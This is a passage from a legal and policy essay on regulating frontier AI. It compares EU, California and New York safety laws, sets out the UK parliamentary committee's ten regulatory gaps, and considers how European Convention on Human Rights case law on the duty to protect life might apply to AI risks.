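There are decent reasons for this ranking. Whether a model discriminates depends heavily on what someone uses it for, and an employer that ranks applicants with it will have high-risk duties of its own. Discrimination law and the GDPR already apply, whereas few other laws make a developer check whether its model could help someone produce nerve gas. But a bias in one popular model reaches every employer that builds on it, and an employer usually cannot remove the bias.

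The Code leaves the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable. For each systemic risk, a signatory defines tiers, usually based on what the model can do, and sets out in advance which are acceptable. It may not go ahead with a model whose risks don't meet its own criteria, and it has to explain its reasoning to the AI Office. The provider of a high-risk system decides which risks are acceptable in much the same way under Article 9.

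### California and New York

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed a stricter bill. It was the first American law on frontier AI safety, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and share a definition of catastrophic risk. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

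| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that triggers the duties | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Further duties for large companies | No separate revenue threshold | Above $500 million in annual revenue | Above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
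| Who enforces | The Commission | The state attorney general | Mainly the state attorney general |

The American definition of catastrophic risk is much narrower than the EU's definition of systemic risk. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), it covers only the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without human oversight, or by evading control. The definition would not cover sixty deaths caused by a model's dangerous medical advice in sixty separate conversations, or discrimination on any scale.

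Both states make a large developer write its own safety rules and then hold the company to them. It must publish a framework explaining how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests its precautions, uses outside assessors and manages models it keeps in-house. In New York, failing to follow this framework is itself a violation. The legislature does not set how safe a model must be. The AEI report defends this approach, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The weakness is that a cautious company with strict commitments has more ways to violate its framework than a careless one with vague commitments.

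The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) call for developers to take due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This is risk-based reasoning, and it gives the people at risk no claim. New York's RAISE Act expressly creates no private right to sue. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, according to the Legislature's digest of the bill, and New York does the same, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). An injured person might therefore never learn that the company had reported the incident. California does give certain safety employees an enforceable right to sue if the company punishes them for raising concerns.

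New York's duty to report also has a gap, because the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign spy agency copied a model, the company might not have to report it until someone was hurt, whereas a signatory of the EU Code would have to do so within five days.

New York is building the means to enforce its law. The state opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026. Spangler (2026) reported plans for a centre to test frontier models independently in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*. A week later the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Federal efforts to override state AI laws could still undo this work.

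### The Commons committee's ten gaps

Britain has no law on frontier models, and its AI Security Institute cannot stop a release. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps. Nobody has defined which harms and risks are acceptable. The government has no statutory power to access a model, require evidence of safety before release, make companies report incidents or halt deployment. No independent body has to verify safety claims. The committee also found insufficient controls on models inside the laboratory, safeguards for releasing weights that no one can recall, remedies for people who suffer harm, and protection for whistleblowers.

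Most of the ten are gaps in risk management, but the committee does not think risk management is enough. It argues that each of five approaches has limits on its own and wants them to work together: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights with remedies, criminal offences for misuse, and an international convention. Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights had started from rights and also called for risk-based rules.

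Much depends on whether developers would owe the proposed duty to prevent harm only to the public at large or to each person a model might injure, who could then sue. Parliament can choose either, as British workplace law shows. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers have a general duty to keep workers safe, which inspectors and criminal courts enforce. An injured worker cannot sue for breach of that duty and has to rely on the ordinary law of negligence.

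The government has since moved towards the committee's position without proposing a law. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, told a parliamentary committee that he was putting forward four principles ahead of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. They are control at every level, transparency, independent verification and using AI for good, according to the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes the core idea as humans always keeping control of AI systems.

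In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill's sponsor, Alex Sobel, also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Such a ban resembles a rule about absolute rights, because a company could not avoid it by showing that the danger was small.

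### The duty to protect life

Article 2 of the ECHR protects the right to life. The Strasbourg court has long read it as both limiting killing by the state and placing a positive obligation on the state to protect people from others. Four judgments show how far that obligation might reach.

In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father. The family argued that the police had ignored the warning signs. The court held that a state violates Article 2 if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of identified people from a third party's crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps within their powers. It added that the duty must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. The family lost its Article 2 claim because the police had not had enough reason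 to think that the teacher would kill.

The *Osman* test suits a threat against a particular person, but not a model that might help someone kill strangers. If a chatbot user told a company that he was about to murder his neighbour, and the company told the police, the test would apply to the police in the usual way.

*Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004) is more useful. People in Istanbul had built homes beside a municipal rubbish tip. In 1991 experts warned the authorities that methane from the tip could explode. It exploded in 1993, killing 39 people, including nine relatives of the man who brought the case. The court held that Article 2 applies to any activity, public or private, in which lives may be at stake, and above all to dangerous industrial activities. A state must have rules for licensing, operating, securing and supervising these activities, and the rules must oblige those responsible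 to take practical precautions. These duties applied without anyone having to identify the future victims by name. The court also stressed the public's right to information.

A court could extend this duty to frontier AI fairly easily. Training a model that can give expert help with a pathogen is a dangerous activity, and the required rules resemble several items on the Commons committee's list. But the danger in Istanbul was easier to identify, because the rubbish tip had neighbours, methane behaves predictably, and the authorities had an expert report about both the tip and the gas.

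*KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* (2024) concerned climate change, a global and gradual danger. A Swiss association of older women and four individuals argued that Switzerland's weak climate policy exposed them to deadly heatwaves. The court rejected the individuals' complaints because a person must show that climate change affects her severely and that she urgently needs protection. Without that requirement, almost anyone could sue. The court accepted the association's complaint because a group can represent people threatened by a shared danger if it is lawfully established, works to protect them and is genuinely qualified to act for them. It found that Switzerland had violated Article 8, mainly because the country had not quantified how much it could still emit and had missed its own earlier target.

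In *Cannavacciuolo v Italy* (2025), the court applied Article 2 to decades of illegal dumping and burning of waste near Naples. Residents did not have to prove that the pollution had caused a particular illness. Scientific uncertainty about its exact effects did not excuse the state from acting, because the authorities had long known of a serious danger. This is probably the most helpful judgment for anyone worried about uncertain AI risks, although here too the harm was tied to a specific area.

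### A claim against the British government

Suppose that early in 2027 an American developer prepares to sell a model in Britain. The developer's own tests suggest the model could help a novice make a pathogen. Nobody has been hurt yet, but a British association that campaigns on AI safety and one of its members complain that the UK has violated their right to life by leaving the company unregulated.

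The claimants would have little chance in a British court, because section 6 of the Human Rights Act excludes failures to propose or pass legislation. A declaration of incompatibility would not help, because a court can make one only about an existing statute. The claimants might still challenge an official for not using an existing power. They would have to take their main complaint, that the necessary power does not exist, to the European Court of Human Rights, which does not require people to try remedies that cannot work.

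The individual would probably lack standing. She faces the same danger as everyone else, and *KlimaSeniorinnen* set a high bar even for elderly women who had shown that heatwaves harmed their health. The association has a better chance, but it would have to persuade the court to apply a rule made for climate change. Some of the judges' reasons for that rule partly apply to AI, such as harm that spreads across generations and the difficulty of relying only on individual lawsuits, but they also insisted that climate change was a special case.

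The claimants have a surprisingly strong case on what the state knew, partly because a government that pays for good research on a danger also produces evidence that can be used against it. In a letter of 29 November 2026, the AI Security Institute (2026) told the Prime Minister that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham read parts of the letter aloud the next day. The letter also described current safety methods as having "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). In October, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had warned MPs of catastrophic risks, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

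The government would reply that knowing a harm is possible is different from knowing about a real risk. The Institute wrote that it was "highly uncertain", whereas the climate judges could rely on the agreed findings of the UN's climate panel. The developer's test results would matter a good deal here, because a warning that a specific model can help with a specific pathogen is closer to the report on the Istanbul tip than a general warning about AI is.

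The test for causation is lenient, since claimants need only show that reasonable measures would have had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm. Stoyanova, the critic of the AI Convention, argues in her work on positive obligations that the court ties causation to how much control the state has over the danger. Britain has little control over a model that a company trains in California. It could keep the model off the British market, but a terrorist could use it elsewhere and the epidemic could still reach London. Switzerland made a similar argument, that its emissions were too small to matter, and the court rejected it because every country's emissions add to the same total. The court's reasoning works less well for AI, because one unregulated developer could cause a disaster even if every other country behaved perfectly.

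The association would most likely lose on reasonableness. The court lets states choose their means, and Britain could point to its Institute, its cyber-security legislation and its plans for the G20. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to the Commons committee in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A court would probably think that was enough in 2027, though it would sound unconvincing after several more years of inaction.

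The claimants would answer that the EU, California and New York already require safety frameworks and incident reports, so such rules are clearly workable. This is their best argument on the point, and it gets stronger each time another legislature passes similar rules. But they lack an agreed standard for judging states. The climate judges could measure Switzerland against the Paris Agreement and its own targets, while the AI Convention sets no thresholds and excludes most research and all national defence.

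Jurisdiction would limit the case more than defeat it. The UK owes duties to people in Britain, so they can complain about what it failed to do at home. They could not bring a case in Strasbourg against the United States, which is not a party to the ECHR, or against France, for example, for hosting a developer. In *Duarte Agostinho v Portugal and 32 Others*, decided on the same day as the Swiss case, the court refused to let six young Portuguese people sue 32 other states over emissions. A claimant who lived in France and sued France would face a different obstacle, because only the Commission may enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models, and nobody can yet sue the EU in Strasbourg.

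Some of these obstacles would disappear after a disaster. If a patient died when an AI-assisted attack shut down a hospital, the family would have no trouble establishing standing. If officials had known of the weakness that the attack exploited and had a cheap way to fix it, *Öneryıldız* would give the family a serious case, but only after the death that the law was supposed to prevent.

A narrower claim might do better than either. In *Guerra v Italy* (1998), the applicants were 40 women who lived about a kilometre from a chemical factory that officials had classed as high-risk. The court found a violation of Article 8 because the state had not given them the information they needed to assess the danger of staying. Residents could argue by analogy that a government holding alarming test results for an AI model must tell the people at risk. They would not have to prove that the government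 should have banned the model. The main obstacle would be secrecy, since publishing details of a biological danger can also endanger people.

### What each foundation misses

In a 2019 article on algorithmic accountability, Lorna McGregor, Daragh Murray and Vivian Ng argued that human-rights law offers a framework for the whole life of an algorithm, with an agreed account of harm and duties for states and businesses. ECNL's *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025) similarly asked the British government for one framework covering public and private AI, and also supported AI safety institutes. This seems right about what rights can contribute early on. A duty like the one in *Öneryıldız* can oblige a government to have a licensing system, and a public that knows this can hold ministers to it. But officials cannot work out from that duty how many evaluations to run or how well to guard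 a model's weights.

Nathalie Smuha's *Beyond the Individual* (2021) argues against relying too heavily on personal claims. She distinguishes harm to individuals, groups and society, and argues that laws which leave enforcement to individuals miss harm to society. For example, a campaign of AI-written propaganda may damage an election without wronging any one voter enough for her to sue. Smuha recommends borrowing from environmental law, including public monitoring and rights to information, participation and access to court that do not depend on proving personal harm. Her proposal would help the association in the British case more than any fine on a developer would.

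Rights-based duties also have trouble protecting people who do not exist yet. Extinction would prevent future generations from ever living, but none of them can appear in court as a victim. Some lawyers want human-rights law to protect them anyway. Stephen Humphreys objects in *Against Future Generations* (2022) that talk of distant descendants diverts attention from people whom powerful actors are harming now. Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, Ayan Garg and Shubhangi Agarwalla replied in 2023 that duties to present and future people support each other. Regulating frontier AI does not require choosing between the two groups, because most of the people at risk from a catastrophe in the next decade are already alive and have rights.

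Risk-based laws handle future and collective harm more easily, because an assessor can estimate deaths without identifying the victims. But someone has to decide how much danger is tolerable, and under the EU's Code and both American state laws, that is currently mostly the developer. A company might accept a one-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe for profits it keeps, while the people exposed to the danger have no say. The Commons committee thinks the decision belongs to a government that answers to Parliament. A human-rights lawyer would add that even a majority should have to justify the risk to the people it exposes and disclose enough for them to object.

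The statutory lists also determine which harms a risk-based law covers. New York's law can count sixty deaths if they happen in one incident, but not if they happen in sixty separate incidents. Rights law has no such threshold, so each of those sixty families could ask why the state had no rules. They could also use discrimination or data-protection law against a model that caused no physical injury. But if the danger is a virus that nobody has made yet, an official's power to delay a model's release would help all of them more than a right to sue afterwards.
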